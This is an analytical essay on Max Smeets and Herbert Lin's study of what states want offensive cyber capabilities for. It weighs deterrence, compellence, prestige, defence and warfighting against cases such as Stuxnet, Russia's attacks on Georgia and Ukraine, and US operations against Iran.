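# Max Smeets and Herbert Lin on what states want offensive cyber capabilities for

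## Offensive cyber capabilities and the four functions of force

An offensive cyber capability lets a state do harm through computer networks, for instance by blinding a radar or shutting down a power grid. In "Offensive Cyber Capabilities: To What Ends?", Max Smeets and Herbert Lin ask whether having one changes what military power can do for a state. In 2018 Smeets was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where Lin was a senior research scholar. They presented the paper that year at CyCon X, a conference that NATO's cyber defence centre held in Tallinn from 29 May to 1 June, and it appeared in the proceedings, *10th International Conference on Cyber Conflict*, edited by Minárik, Jakschis and Lindström (2018). The conference's topic was "maximising effects in cyberspace", according to NATO's strategic communications centre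 (StratCom COE), but Smeets and Lin asked what purpose those effects would serve.

US officials already counted more than 30 states developing offensive cyber capabilities in 2016, a figure that Skingsley (2023) repeats in *Offensive cyber operations*. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, put the number of countries able to launch cyberattacks at "well over 100". The counts presumably differ so much because almost any government can find somebody to break into a computer, while far fewer are building a force to do it. In the abstract on CISAC's page for *Offensive Cyber Capabilities*, Smeets and Lin start from the observation that interest in these capabilities has grown faster than knowledge of what they are good for.

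### Capability, operation and espionage

Egloff and Shires (2021), in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and State Violence*, define an offensive cyber capability as the combination of people, technology and organization that makes an offensive cyber operation possible. The technology includes knowledge of weaknesses in software, tools to exploit them and servers from which to direct an attack. A state also needs people who can build, test and use those tools, and an institution that can get the legal authority to act.

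An offensive cyber operation is a single use of this capability against a target. In June 2019, for example, US Cyber Command carried out an operation that disabled the systems of a group that had been tracking shipping for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Cyber Command had the capability before the operation and still had most of it the next day.

The difference matters because little of a cyber capability stays usable for long. The 2017 journal editorial *Introduction to the special issue on strategic dimensions of offensive cyber operations* points out that the smallest change in how a target's computers are set up can make a cyber weapon useless against it. An attacker therefore needs detailed and current intelligence, and may have to gain access long before the attack. Egloff and Shires cite Smeets and Lin, among others, for the conclusion that states assemble people and tools anew for each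 mission rather than hold a standing arsenal of cyber weapons. A general can learn something about the next battle by counting an enemy's tanks, but cyber capabilities can't be counted in the same way.

*The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) defines these operations as computer activities to "disrupt, deny, degrade, and/or destroy". They commonly have four stages: the attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), gets in (intrusion), gains wider permissions (privilege escalation) and delivers the code that does the damage (the payload).

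Espionage falls outside his definition, since a spy copies information and leaves the system running. In the 2017 editorial, however, offensive operations include both "cyber exploitation", which breaches the confidentiality of information, and "cyberattack", which corrupts information or makes it unavailable. This broader definition has some merit, because spies and saboteurs use the same techniques to get into a network, and a government that finds an intruder cannot be sure which it has found. But the narrower definition works better for a question about the uses of force, because espionage alone is not a use of force.

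### Art's four functions

The paper's subtitle echoes "To What Ends Military Power?", a 1980 article in the journal *International Security* by the American political scientist Robert Art. Art asked, among other things, how nuclear weapons had affected the usefulness of force. He sorted the uses of military power into defence, deterrence, compellence and swaggering, according to what the state is trying to achieve.

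A state uses force for defence when it wards off an attack or limits the damage from one, as British fighter pilots did against German bombers in 1940. Art also counts striking first as defence if the state believes an attack is imminent (a pre-emptive strike) or inevitable (a preventive one). This definition is broad, and many wars would count as defence if the attacker's account of them were accepted.

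Deterrence means threatening harm to keep an opponent from doing something. In 1995 the Turkish parliament declared that a Greek extension of territorial waters in the Aegean from six miles to twelve would be a reason for war, and Greece has not extended them. Ateşoğlu (2024), in *Military Power and International Security*, discusses this case as coercion. By Art's definition it is deterrence, since Turkey wanted Greece to keep the existing limit.

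Compellence means threatening or inflicting harm so that an opponent changes what it is already doing. Turkey had for years asked Syria to stop Kurdish separatists from attacking Turkey. Ateşoğlu recounts that in September 1998 Turkey issued an open military threat and reportedly moved reinforcements to the border. Syria signed an agreement the next month and expelled a separatist leader. Art calls deterrence a passive use of force and compellence an active one. He considers a deterrent threat successful if nobody has to carry it out, and a compellent threat successful to the extent that the opponent quickly does what the threatening state wants.

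Swaggering is Art's word for displaying military power to gain prestige. It includes holding parades and exercises, and buying whatever weapon the leading powers have. A student essay on Art's scheme, *The Use of Force in the International System and its Contemporary Examples* (2023), gives North Korea as a current example. That seems fair for the parades, although its missiles plainly deter as well.

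It is normal for the same capability to serve two functions. Turkey used the same armed forces in the same decade to deter Greece and to compel Syria, making a different demand of each. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes fending off an assault from making someone afraid to attempt one. The same artillery can do both. He argues that fending off an assault works whatever the attacker wants, whereas the power to hurt works only on an opponent with something to lose.

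A weapon can still suit one function much better than another. Art concluded that nuclear weapons had made defence less important and strengthened deterrence and swaggering, and that fear of escalation had kept states from using them physically for compellence since 1945. Smeets and Lin find that the value of cyber capabilities also varies by function. These capabilities have little value for deterrence unless the threat comes from a state with a credible reputation, real value for compellence and defence, and unclear value for prestige.

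### Counterforce and countervalue capabilities

Art classifies uses of force by purpose, while Smeets, in his solo article, classifies cyber capabilities by target, using terms from nuclear planning. States design counterforce capabilities for targets that matter to a military operation, and countervalue capabilities for an opponent's vital assets, such as its electricity, water supply, telecommunications or public health system.

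The code itself does not determine which kind a capability is. Nuclear planners could classify weapons partly by a missile's range and its warhead's yield in megatons. Smeets argues that distance means little on a network, and that no convention exists for measuring how destructive a piece of code is, because that depends on what it hits. Both kinds of capability can exploit flaws in hardware, software or networks, and both can reach machines that have no connection to the internet.

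Smeets gives two examples of attempts to stop a nuclear programme and classes them differently. In September 2007 Israel allegedly used a program called Suter to feed Syria's air defences a false picture of the sky, and Israeli fighters flew in unnoticed and bombed a reactor. Smeets classes this use of code against air defences as counterforce. He classes Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme directly by sabotaging its uranium centrifuges, as countervalue.

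His other countervalue example is the attack of 23 December 2015, when hackers took down almost 60 electrical substations in Ukraine and left more than 230,000 people without power for several hours.

Some cases are hard to classify, and Smeets concedes that the two categories are ideal types. He classifies Russia's 2008 attack on Georgian networks as counterforce because it coincided with the arrival of Russian troops and made it harder for Georgia to command and supply its forces. But the attackers flooded news sites, banks and schools with traffic, and those are not obviously military targets. Austin Long (2017), in an earlier paper on planning for cyber war, counted any target with significant military utility as counterforce, including some industries that support a war, such as a munitions plant. It is hard to say whether the power station that supplies the plant would also count.

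Smeets also argues that a single counterforce capability is probably cheaper than a countervalue one, because the industrial control systems that run a power grid or a waterworks are difficult to attack. A full set of counterforce capabilities, however, probably costs more. A state that wants to respond to an opponent's military moves in any domain needs a separate counterforce capability for each domain, and has to keep all of them working as the targets change. It can use the same countervalue capability wherever the opponent attacks.

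Suppose, for illustration, that a tool against a power grid costs three times as much as one against a single kind of military target. A state that expects trouble in five domains would then spend five units on counterforce tools, one for each domain, or three on a single countervalue tool, before upkeep. Smeets compares this choice with the historian John Lewis Gaddis's account of containment, the Cold War policy of checking Soviet expansion. Relying on nuclear weapons was cheap but inflexible, while being ready to defend any territory by any means was flexible but strained the budget.

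This thought experiment has no budget figures behind it and seems to hold only for one opponent at a time. If small differences between targets can defeat a cyber weapon, a tool for one country's grid will often fail on another's. A state with several enemies would then need several countervalue capabilities, each with its own upkeep, and much of the saving could disappear. It is also unclear whether anyone would believe a threat to black out a city over a skirmish at sea.

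### Where the familiar purposes fit

Smeets and Lin use Art's four functions of force to classify what states want offensive cyber capabilities for. Other discussions tend to list coercion, warfighting, signalling, intelligence, and competition below armed conflict, purposes that fit Art's functions only in part.

Coercion is the common name for deterrence and compellence together. Warfighting overlaps with defence, which in Art's sense includes striking first. But a state can also fight to take something, and Art's four functions have no separate place for conquest. Russia's cyberattacks on Georgia, for example, supported an invasion, unless one accepts Moscow's account of the 2008 war. Signalling is not a separate function either. It is part of both deterrence, where the message is a warning, and swaggering, where the message is mostly about the sender.

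Art's four functions leave out intelligence. They also leave out steady competition below armed conflict, at least as Harknett and Smeets (2020) described it two years later in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, with cyber campaigns as an alternative to war. Some purposes are on neither list. According to the journalist David Sanger, whom Smeets quotes, the American operation behind Stuxnet was meant both to set back Iran's nuclear work and to persuade Israel that there was a better way than an air strike. The first aim fits preventive defence well enough, but calming an ally is not one of Art's functions.

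A single operation can also serve more than one function. In June 2019, after mine attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf and Iran's shooting-down of an American drone, Cyber Command disabled a group that tracked ships. This looks like defence if the aim was to protect shipping, but more like deterrence if it was a response to the loss of the drone. The episode interests Egloff and Shires because President Trump had just called off an air strike after a general told him that 150 people would die. They classify operations by whether a state uses a cyber capability instead of other means of violence, as part of them or in addition to them. This classification is more useful for judging how much harm an operation does than for identifying what the state wanted from it.

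### Reasoning from cases

Smeets and Lin support their answers with what they call "a wide range of cases". They reason from examples and do not run a statistical test, which would need a full set of operations and a count of how often each function succeeded.

Nobody outside government could have assembled such a set in 2018. Michael Hayden, who directed both the National Security Agency and the CIA, recalled that in the early 2000s even the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was classified. The public record is mostly what victims discovered, officials chose to admit or somebody leaked, and it probably overrepresents large or clumsy operations. Successful deterrence leaves little to record anyway. Smeets and Lin argue for compellence partly on the grounds that the victim of a cyber operation can give in without the public ever knowing, so if they are right, the best evidence for their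 view is also the least likely to become public.

Smeets's solo article cannot fill the gap, because he sets aside the value of threats and looks only at capabilities in use. Even those cases need a lot of interpretation. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The malware contained several coding errors, and the attackers executed the attack badly. Smeets suggests that the attack might still have helped Iran by showing that it would not back down after others had used cyber weapons against it. He may be right, but the same facts are also consistent with Iran having gained nothing.

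## Deterrence, compellence and prestige

Deterrence, compellence and swaggering all depend on what other people believe. Threats have to be credible, and displays meant to earn prestige need an audience. Cyber capabilities are hard to use for these purposes because most of them work only as long as the target doesn't know about them.

### Deterrence and the problem of showing a weapon

In their abstract on CISAC's website, Smeets and Lin find that offensive cyber capabilities are not particularly effective at deterring military action, except when the threat comes from a state with a credible reputation. Neuman and Poznansky (2016) explain the difficulty in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*. A threatened opponent has to judge how much damage the other state could do and whether it is resolved to do it. The damage from missiles and aircraft is fairly easy to judge, because states test missiles publicly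 and fly their fighters at air shows. But a state that threatens to hack the floodgates of a particular dam has told the owner what to repair. The owner then hardens the system or disconnects it from the internet, which makes the threat worthless. If the state keeps the threat vague to avoid this, the opponent can't tell whether the state could carry it out.

A reputation partly solves the problem. If a state has broken into well-defended networks before, an opponent can believe it would succeed again and still not know which vulnerability to fix. But past success doesn't show that the state currently has access to anything the opponent values. The attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 needed months of planning and reconnaissance. Past success also doesn't show that a state would carry out its threat.

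Neuman and Poznansky propose that a state deliberately give up a weapon by privately telling its opponent about an undiscovered flaw (a zero-day) in the opponent's own system, which the opponent can then repair. The opponent can infer that the state has other tools at least as damaging. It can also see that the state was willing to sacrifice something that took time and skill to find, and can judge from the flaw's value how serious the dispute is. The inference about the remaining tools looks weakest, because a state with only one good tool could bluff by giving it away. Neuman and Poznansky concede that the opponent may misread the disclosure, and that repairing one flaw may disable several other tools that depend on it. They also expect such threats to work only over lesser interests, since the United States, for example, would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

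Some officials think a general display of skill is enough to deter attacks. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, who heads Britain's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, confirmed that the National Cyber Force conducts offensive operations, and said hostile states must understand that there will be consequences for their own. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, doubts that this works. He points out in Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) that few could question American skill after the sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme and Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance. Yet attacks on the United States did not decline, and its rivals hurried to catch up. In September 2026 Ferren, Segal and Doshi wrote in *The Cyber Gap* that the United States still lacked a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking.

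Smeets and Lin could reply that a state needs a reputation for carrying out its threats as well as for skill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* describes how President Biden warned Russia in mid-2021 that the United States would act if Russia kept harbouring ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Washington turned its attention to the war and did not act on the warning. By 2023 ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had resurged. So the United States may have had a reputation for skill but not for following through. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the exception hard to test, because whenever a threat fails, somebody can say afterwards that the reputation was not credible enough.

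Most of this evidence is about deterring cyberattacks, whereas Smeets and Lin's verdict is about military action. Libicki (2022), in *Obnoxious Deterrence*, finds little sign that US penalties have permanently reduced hostile cyber activity. In the study for Chatham House, a London research institute, Skingsley concludes that merely possessing offensive cyber capabilities does not appear to deter hostile cyber activity that falls short of a use of force, as most of it does. Skingsley wants governments to work out which threats they could deter this way, and warns that vague talk of deterrence can detract from defending their own networks.

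Evidence on whether cyber threats help to deter an invasion is harder to find, and such threats would rarely be made alone anyway. In *Beyond ‘Cyber’ in Deterrence* (2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Louise Marie Hurel and Gareth Mott recommend that governments announce which cyber activity they will not accept and prepare responses that include sanctions and restrictions on market access. A government can announce such a limit without revealing a secret vulnerability, because the punishment it threatens need not be a cyber operation.

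### Compellence and the reasons for giving in

Smeets and Lin think better of compellence. One of their reasons has to do with reputation, and in steps it runs roughly like this:

1. A leader who gives in to a foreign demand loses face if people can see why.
2. Conventional force is hard to hide, so people usually can see why.
3. The effects of a cyber operation do not have to become public.
4. A leader can therefore back down after a cyber operation without losing face, which makes backing down easier and calms the conflict.

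Their other reason is that an attacker may be able to undo the effects, unlike the damage to a bombed bridge. If so, the opponent may know that backing down will restore what the paper calls the "old" situation, as Fischerkeller's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* reports from the full text.

In his solo article, Smeets gives three conditions under which an attack on an opponent's vital assets could work in this way. He imagines a state that is attacked and strikes back at something the attacker values.

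The retaliation has to do harm that the opponent considers substantial. Smeets thinks this often requires effects outside computers, such as wrecking a power plant. He also thinks cyberattacks have an advantage over bombs, which damage whatever lies within their radius. A cyberattack could instead target all the hospitals in a country that run a certain system, wherever they are.

The opponent must also know who struck and why. Attackers in cyberspace usually want to be able to deny involvement, but here deniability is a disadvantage. The opponent has to distinguish the retaliation from other activity on its networks, and in early 2017 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 188 "high-level cyber attacks" in three months. This problem led to early discussion of "loud" cyber weapons, whose origin would be obvious.

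Finally, the attacker must be able to stop or reverse the effect at any time, and the defender must be unable to do either. Smeets says the simplest design is a very large flood of traffic from many infected computers, directed by several servers so that the defender cannot easily shut it down. Another is a program that copies a victim's data before wiping the disks, so that the attacker can later return the data.

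### A case of data withheld and returned

Suppose country A has closed a strait to country B's ships. B breaks into the computers of A's customs service, copies the records, and wipes the originals and backups. B's ambassador then returns the files for one small port to prove that B has the records. The ambassador tells A's foreign minister in private that B will return the rest when the strait reopens, so A knows who attacked it and why.

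Suppose also that A loses $30 million a day in uncollected duties and would need 60 days to rebuild the records from paper files. Holding out would cost A $1.8 billion, so if it values the closure of the strait at $1 billion, it should give in. But if A hesitates for 30 days while it rebuilds, the remaining loss is only $900 million. That is less than the value of the closure, so A has more reason to hold out than it did at the start. B's leverage is greatest on the first day and shrinks as A repairs the damage. With better backups, A might recover in ten days, and B could threaten a loss of at most $300 million.

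A also has to believe that giving in will end the matter. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, consider providing this reassurance perhaps the hardest part of coercion. B may have altered the records before returning them. It can also keep a copy, and it still knows A's network, so it could do the same thing next year in a dispute over fishing rights. Even if B reverses the effect, it doesn't restore the old situation, because A can't be sure that the danger has gone.

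Smeets compares operations of this kind with economic sanctions, which also do harm until the opponent changes its behaviour. Sanctions are public, so yielding to them damages a government's reputation, while yielding to a covert operation may not. Lonergan and Poznansky note that sanctions are difficult to repeal, which makes a promise to lift them less convincing. B, by contrast, could return the customs files in an afternoon. But sanctions can last for years, and often they have to, while B has 60 days. Many experts think that the desire for sanctions relief helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, after a long effort by many countries.

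### The dilemma of reversible harm

Smeets recognizes that his conditions conflict. An effect outside cyberspace, such as a flooded valley, is hard to reverse, while one that stays inside cyberspace is easier to reverse but may be too small to matter to the opponent.

The dilemma is real, though it seems less strict than he suggests. In the customs case nothing physical breaks, and $1.8 billion is a large sum for many governments. A power cut falls somewhere in between, because people feel it in their homes but engineers can end it quickly if nobody has damaged the equipment. But even a reversible effect can cause permanent harm. For example, patients could die if an attacker blocked a hospital's computers for a week before releasing them.

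A recent blackout shows how hard it is to know how much control an attacker had. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and much of the city lost power, which unnamed officials attributed to a cyber operation. According to Ars Technica's *Unnamed officials tell NYT precise cyber op took out Venezuela's power grid* (2026), the outage lasted only minutes for most residents, but three days in some neighbourhoods near the base where the soldiers seized Maduro. If a cyber operation caused this, the attackers had impressive control over power in most of the city. However, in CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, Brumfield (2026) describes videos and photographs of serious physical damage to at least three substations, so explosives or gunfire may explain some of the outage. She also notes that a widely cited report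 of a cyberattack relied on anonymous sources and included no forensic evidence. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026) leaves open whether US Cyber Command contributed disruption, reconnaissance or both. The blackout also can't show whether Maduro would have made a concession to restore power, because the Americans had come to seize him.

Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, objects to reversibility itself, at least in a militarized crisis, when both sides feel pressed for time and think war is a serious possibility. He draws on Schelling's argument that the advantage in a crisis goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A state that announces it can undo its attack can still back down, which the opponent may take as weak commitment and press harder.

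Fischerkeller's objection doesn't show that reversible attacks must be read as weak. A kidnapper has to be able to release the hostage, or the family would have nothing to pay for, but nobody concludes that he will release the hostage for free. Similarly, B looks weak only if A expects it to return the records with the strait still closed. A might well expect that in a crisis, because a state that was ready to fight would have more reason to do lasting damage, so Fischerkeller's worry is fair as a point about what an opponent may believe.

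Fischerkeller's other evidence slightly weakens his argument. He cites Jacquelyn Schneider's study of crisis wargames that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after they had attacked with conventional weapons, and many said they feared escalation. If cyber operations frighten people that much, an opponent might not see even a reversible one as a sign of weakness. However, the games also give good reason to doubt Smeets and Lin's hope that such an operation would calm a crisis. Fischerkeller does see value in reversible effects outside a crisis, where they let a state show its displeasure at limited risk.

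### Clear to a government, hidden from its public

The argument about saving face has to be consistent with the condition that the target knows who struck and why. A private message can meet that condition and still let the target save face, as the ambassador's does in the customs case. Neuman and Poznansky had already argued in 2016 that a private cyber threat would let the victim concede quietly and explain its new policy however it liked.

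Only the demand in such a message has to stay secret. The citizens of A can know that the customs computers are down, and even that B is responsible. A's government can then reopen the strait a few weeks later and give some other reason. But the demand gets harder to hide as the damage grows, because more people look for an explanation. Requiring substantial harm therefore makes both secrecy and reversibility harder to achieve.

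One exchange came close to the private message that the argument requires. In December 2024 Chinese officials met members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva. According to SecurityWeek's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the Chinese side made indirect and somewhat ambiguous remarks about Volt Typhoon, a campaign of intrusions into American infrastructure. The Americans understood them as an admission, and as a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan. So a government can make itself understood in private without being explicit. But the remarks had leaked to the press by the following April, as Paganini (2025) reported in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. Four months might give a leader enough time to make a concession, but not confidence that it would stay hidden. The exchange was also an attempt at deterrence, and the Americans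 had no damage to conceal.

Damage usually attracts more attention. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers began tampering with refrigeration controls at more than 700 retail sites in France, destroying large amounts of food and starting fires in at least 15 places. Within a month, Newsweek reports, the French authorities publicly blamed a unit affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran denied responsibility. The French government chose to name a culprit, and one that wanted to give in quietly could have kept its suspicions to itself, but the fires would still have been public.

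### How often cyber coercion works

The public record supports sceptics of cyber coercion. In a quantitative analysis in *Cyber Strategy*, Valeriano (2018) reports that disruption, espionage and degradation all usually failed to produce political concessions. Such data would miss secret concessions, so the true success rate could be higher, though outsiders will rarely be able to check.

The data also provide little evidence about crises. Fischerkeller reviewed the disputes that Valeriano and his co-authors used and found none that scholars would class as a militarized crisis. He criticizes a later brief by Benjamin Jensen and Valeriano for claiming that cyber options can help calm deadly disputes. In the underlying experiment, participants first said whether they wanted to escalate. The researchers then checked whether those who did not want to escalate preferred options that the researchers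 themselves had labelled de-escalatory. The experiment did not show how an opponent would interpret those options.

Lonergan and Poznansky accept most of the sceptics' case but think the sceptics hold cyber operations to an unusually high standard. Sanctions and bombing often fail too. The United States dropped millions of tons of explosives during the Vietnam War and still lost. Leaders keep using such tools because they have no better ones, or because they want to be seen doing something at little risk. The opponent may notice this and take the choice of a tool that involves little effort or risk as evidence of weak resolve.

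This comparison seems right, and it makes Smeets and Lin's verdict on compellence look somewhat too generous. Their two reasons explain why a government might find it easier to give in to a cyber operation than to an equally harmful bombing campaign, but they don't show that a cyber operation can do that much harm. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* points out that states often use coercive cyber operations during regional disputes, alongside military threats and sanctions. If the opponent then gives way, it is very difficult to tell how much the cyber operation contributed.

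### Prestige and humiliation

Smeets and Lin consider it unclear how useful cyber capabilities are for swaggering, because these capabilities are largely immaterial and don't last. A state can show off an aircraft carrier in foreign ports for decades, but it can't display code in the same way. If it published the code to prove its skill, it would help its opponents repair their systems, and the code might not work a year later anyway.

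A state can still show off the organization that writes the code. In November 2026 King Charles opened a new headquarters in Lancashire for Britain's National Cyber Force. The public can see the building and its uniformed staff, and it will outlast any piece of software. Healey, in Newsweek, suspects that much of the new openness about cyber operations is aimed at a domestic audience, because commands want bigger budgets, operators want promotion and politicians want to be seen to act. If he is right, governments do swagger with cyber capabilities, though partly to secure funding at home.

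In his solo article, Smeets makes the stronger claim that cyber operations can achieve "a form of psychological ascendancy". Air raids frighten people, but he thinks cyber operations work more subtly, by exposing an opponent's weakness and eroding its confidence. In his oldest example, from 1903, Guglielmo Marconi was minutes away from demonstrating long-distance wireless telegraphy to an audience in London when the receiver began to print the word "rats" and a rude verse about him. Nevil Maskelyne, a magician enlisted by the Eastern Telegraph Company, had sent the messages, showing that the system was much less secure than Marconi claimed.

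Smeets sees the same effect in modern operations. Stuxnet made some of Iran's best engineers look incompetent, because they could not explain why their centrifuges were failing. After Israeli aircraft evaded Syria's air defences in 2007, the Syrian government first claimed that they had bombed empty desert. President Assad later called the target a conventional military installation.

But an attacker can humiliate a rival without gaining prestige. Humiliation lowers the victim's standing, which even an anonymous attacker can do, while prestige requires an audience that knows whom to admire. Maskelyne's trick embarrassed Marconi and presumably helped the telegraph company by making wireless look unreliable, but it gave nobody a reason to think more highly of telegraph cables. Iran's engineers were just as humiliated in the years before outsiders found Stuxnet as afterwards, but the attackers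 could not have gained any public prestige from it during those years.

Publicity also conflicts with the argument about compellence. Smeets notes that an attacker can disclose an operation at once, later when the timing suits, or never. He argues that keeping quiet makes future compellence easier because it makes the attacker more credible. An attacker that publicizes an operation to embarrass a rival gives up that advantage, and the next government it tries to compel has less reason to trust it to keep quiet.

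Smeets suggests that Shamoon, the badly executed attack on Saudi Aramco, "perhaps even enhanced" Iran's political standing at a time when Iran had hardly developed its cyber capability. Shamoon's code was full of errors, so it is unlikely to have earned Iran admiration for skill. If Iran gained anything, it was a reputation for retaliating, which is more useful for deterrence than for prestige.

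## Defence, warfighting, intelligence and competition below armed conflict

Smeets and Lin discuss the defensive use of offensive cyber capabilities favourably but briefly. In the abstract on CISAC's website, they write that these capabilities could give a state both a pre-emptive and a preventive strike option. A pre-emptive strike aims to stop an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop one that may be years away.

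### Striking first

Pre-emption leaves little time to gain the access that many cyber operations need beforehand. Lin and Zegart, in *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*, give the example of a back door that hackers install in advance and later use to deliver code. If a government learns on Monday that an opponent will fire missiles on Thursday, its hackers are unlikely to reach the launch computers in time unless they already have a way in. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, argues in the same volume that cyber operations therefore need intelligence that is global, continuous and up to the minute.

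This preparation is risky as well as expensive. An opponent that finds the back door may mistake spying for sabotage, and in a crisis it may strike first.

Prevention allows years of preparation, and Stuxnet is the best-known example. The journalist David Sanger, whom Smeets quotes, traces the operation to 2006. President George W. Bush had often complained to his advisers that he seemed to have to choose between a war with Iran and an Iranian bomb, and he kept asking for a "third option". US Strategic Command, which oversees the American nuclear arsenal, came up with one, which became the sabotage operation known as Olympic Games.

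Lin and Zegart note that Stuxnet is widely credited with slowing Iran's nuclear progress before the worm was discovered in 2010. One estimate puts the delay at about a year. The Iranians' own caution caused some of the disruption. A participant quoted by Healey (2024) in *Cyber Effects in Warfare* recalled that when a few centrifuges failed, engineers would shut down whole stands of 164 machines to look for sabotage.

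Stuxnet delayed the choice that Bush wanted to avoid but did not remove it. In 2025, nineteen years after the search for a third option began, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, has confirmed that Cyber Command supported the bombing, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The delay may still have been worthwhile, since it gave diplomats time.

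A public case of cyber pre-emption is harder to find. Sanger and his colleague William Broad concluded in 2017 that the United States had been sabotaging North Korean missiles before launch, because an unusually high share of tests seemed to fail. But missiles also fail for ordinary reasons, and sabotaging a test is closer to prevention than to stopping an imminent attack. Smeets and Lin's verdict therefore seems right for prevention, if an option to delay an opponent is enough, but is still mostly theoretical for pre-emption.

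### Two ways to support a battle

A state at war can use cyber operations alongside its other forces. Smeets says the benefit depends on force integration, meaning how well commanders combine the two, and he distinguishes two forms of it.

In what he calls pooled interdependence, cyber and conventional forces do separate jobs that contribute to the same goal. His example is Russia's war against Georgia in 2008. Researchers watched the attackers assemble networks of hijacked computers and activate them shortly before the first Russian air strikes. Healey cites a review that found reduced service on 35% of Georgia's internet networks. The country's national bank suspended electronic services for 11 days. The disruption made it harder for the government to respond and to tell the world what was happening, but Russian troops would still have invaded if the cyberattacks had failed.

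In sequential interdependence, the cyber operation produces something that the next step needs. Smeets's example is Israel's air strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007. The Israeli F-15s and F-16s had no stealth technology, so they allegedly relied on code that made Syria's radar screens show an empty sky. Unlike jamming, this would not have alerted the radar operators. Israel has not confirmed how it was done, so the case illustrates what such an attack could achieve but is weaker evidence of what happened in 2007.

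Smeets argues that sequential use of cyber capabilities may gain more but is also riskier, because a failure can ruin everything that follows. Suppose, for illustration, that a large raid that bombs the radars first has a 70% chance of success. A smaller raid that relies on code to blind the radars has a 95% chance if the code works, but only a 20% chance if it doesn't. The smaller raid is the better choice only if the code has more than a two-in-three chance of working. If the code were only added to the large raid, its failure would leave the chance of success at 70%.

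Nobody knows the real number. Healey thinks one cyber operation may be astoundingly effective and a seemingly identical one may fail entirely, with no way to tell beforehand which will work. A commander can limit the damage by checking that the deception is working before the aircraft cross the border. Time is another problem. In 2011 American officials considered using a cyber operation to disable Libya's air defences before an air campaign, but decided against it. One of them later said they had run out of time.

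### What the war in Ukraine adds

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a much better test than Georgia, because the war has been long and the defenders were prepared. The day before the invasion in February 2022, Russian military intelligence launched data-wiping attacks on hundreds of systems in Ukraine's government and its IT, energy and financial organizations. Russian hackers also disrupted Viasat, a commercial satellite network that Ukrainian commanders used, but the Ukrainians switched to other means of communication. In April the Russians planted malware in high-voltage substations and set it to cut the power on the 8th, but it failed.

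These operations were separate contributions, much like those in Georgia, but they achieved less. Healey thinks many of them were useful to the forces on the ground, but he quotes a judgement in *The Economist* that they had no "systemic effects" and were arguably less cost-effective than shells and missiles. The result also reflects Ukraine's defence, which had help from technology companies, volunteers and US Cyber Command. Healey warns that another country might not hold out as well.

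The clearest sequential successes that Healey describes are small. A Ukrainian commander claimed his unit hacked the video feed of a Russian drone, worked out where the drone was based and had the site shelled. Ukrainian officers also say they insert malicious code into Russian drones in flight. If such an attempt fails, the unit has lost very little and can try again on the next drone, whereas Israel could have lost aircraft and crews if its deception over Syria had failed. The Ukrainian examples suggest that sequential use is most practical when failure has minor consequences, although they rest on claims by one side in a war.

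American commanders have more ambitious plans. According to Nextgov's *How Cyber Command contributed to Operation Epic Fury against Iran* (2026), Caine said that cyber and space forces were among the "first movers" in the American attack on Iran in early 2026. He said they had disrupted communications and sensors and left Iran unable to see, coordinate or respond effectively. If he is right, this was sequential integration on a very large scale. But he spoke within days of the first strikes and gave no way to separate the effects of cyber operations from those of space operations. WiredGov's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* notes that retaliatory cyber activity was already taking place.

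Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos think describing cyber operations as support understates what they can do. In their chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, they argue that a long wartime cyber campaign could wear down an opponent's capacity to fight, recover and govern. Russia has tried something like this in Ukraine, so far without much success.

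### Is cyber conflict mostly spying?

Art's four functions omit intelligence, which may be what states use computer networks for most. In the essays that Chesney, Smeets and colleagues published as *Policy Roundtable*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner argues that competition in cyberspace is largely an intelligence contest. By this he means that rivals do five things:

- collect more and better information about each other
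- put it to practical use, for instance by copying a weapon
- undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances
- sabotage each other's intelligence capabilities
- prepare access and sources in case of war

Unlike a war, an intelligence contest does not have to end. A state does well in one if it knows more than its rival and avoids creating new dangers. Chesney and Smeets therefore point out that if Rovner is right, victory in cyberspace is not achievable.

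Michael Warner, a historian at Cyber Command, objects that secrecy has always kept intelligence work small, whereas cyberspace allows something like covert action on an enormous scale. By the end of the 2016 US election, a Russian organization in St Petersburg could reach millions of Americans through its social media accounts. Warner thinks activity on this scale has become different in kind from earlier intelligence work. Chesney and Smeets add that an operation may become harder to keep secret as it grows.

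Harknett and Smeets build on Warner's point. They define a cyber campaign as a series of coordinated operations whose results add up over time to a strategic advantage, meaning a shift in the distribution of power in the attacker's favour. The attacker can gain this advantage without threatening anyone or starting a war. Their main case is China, which looks like the most peaceful cyber power if only disruptive attacks are counted.

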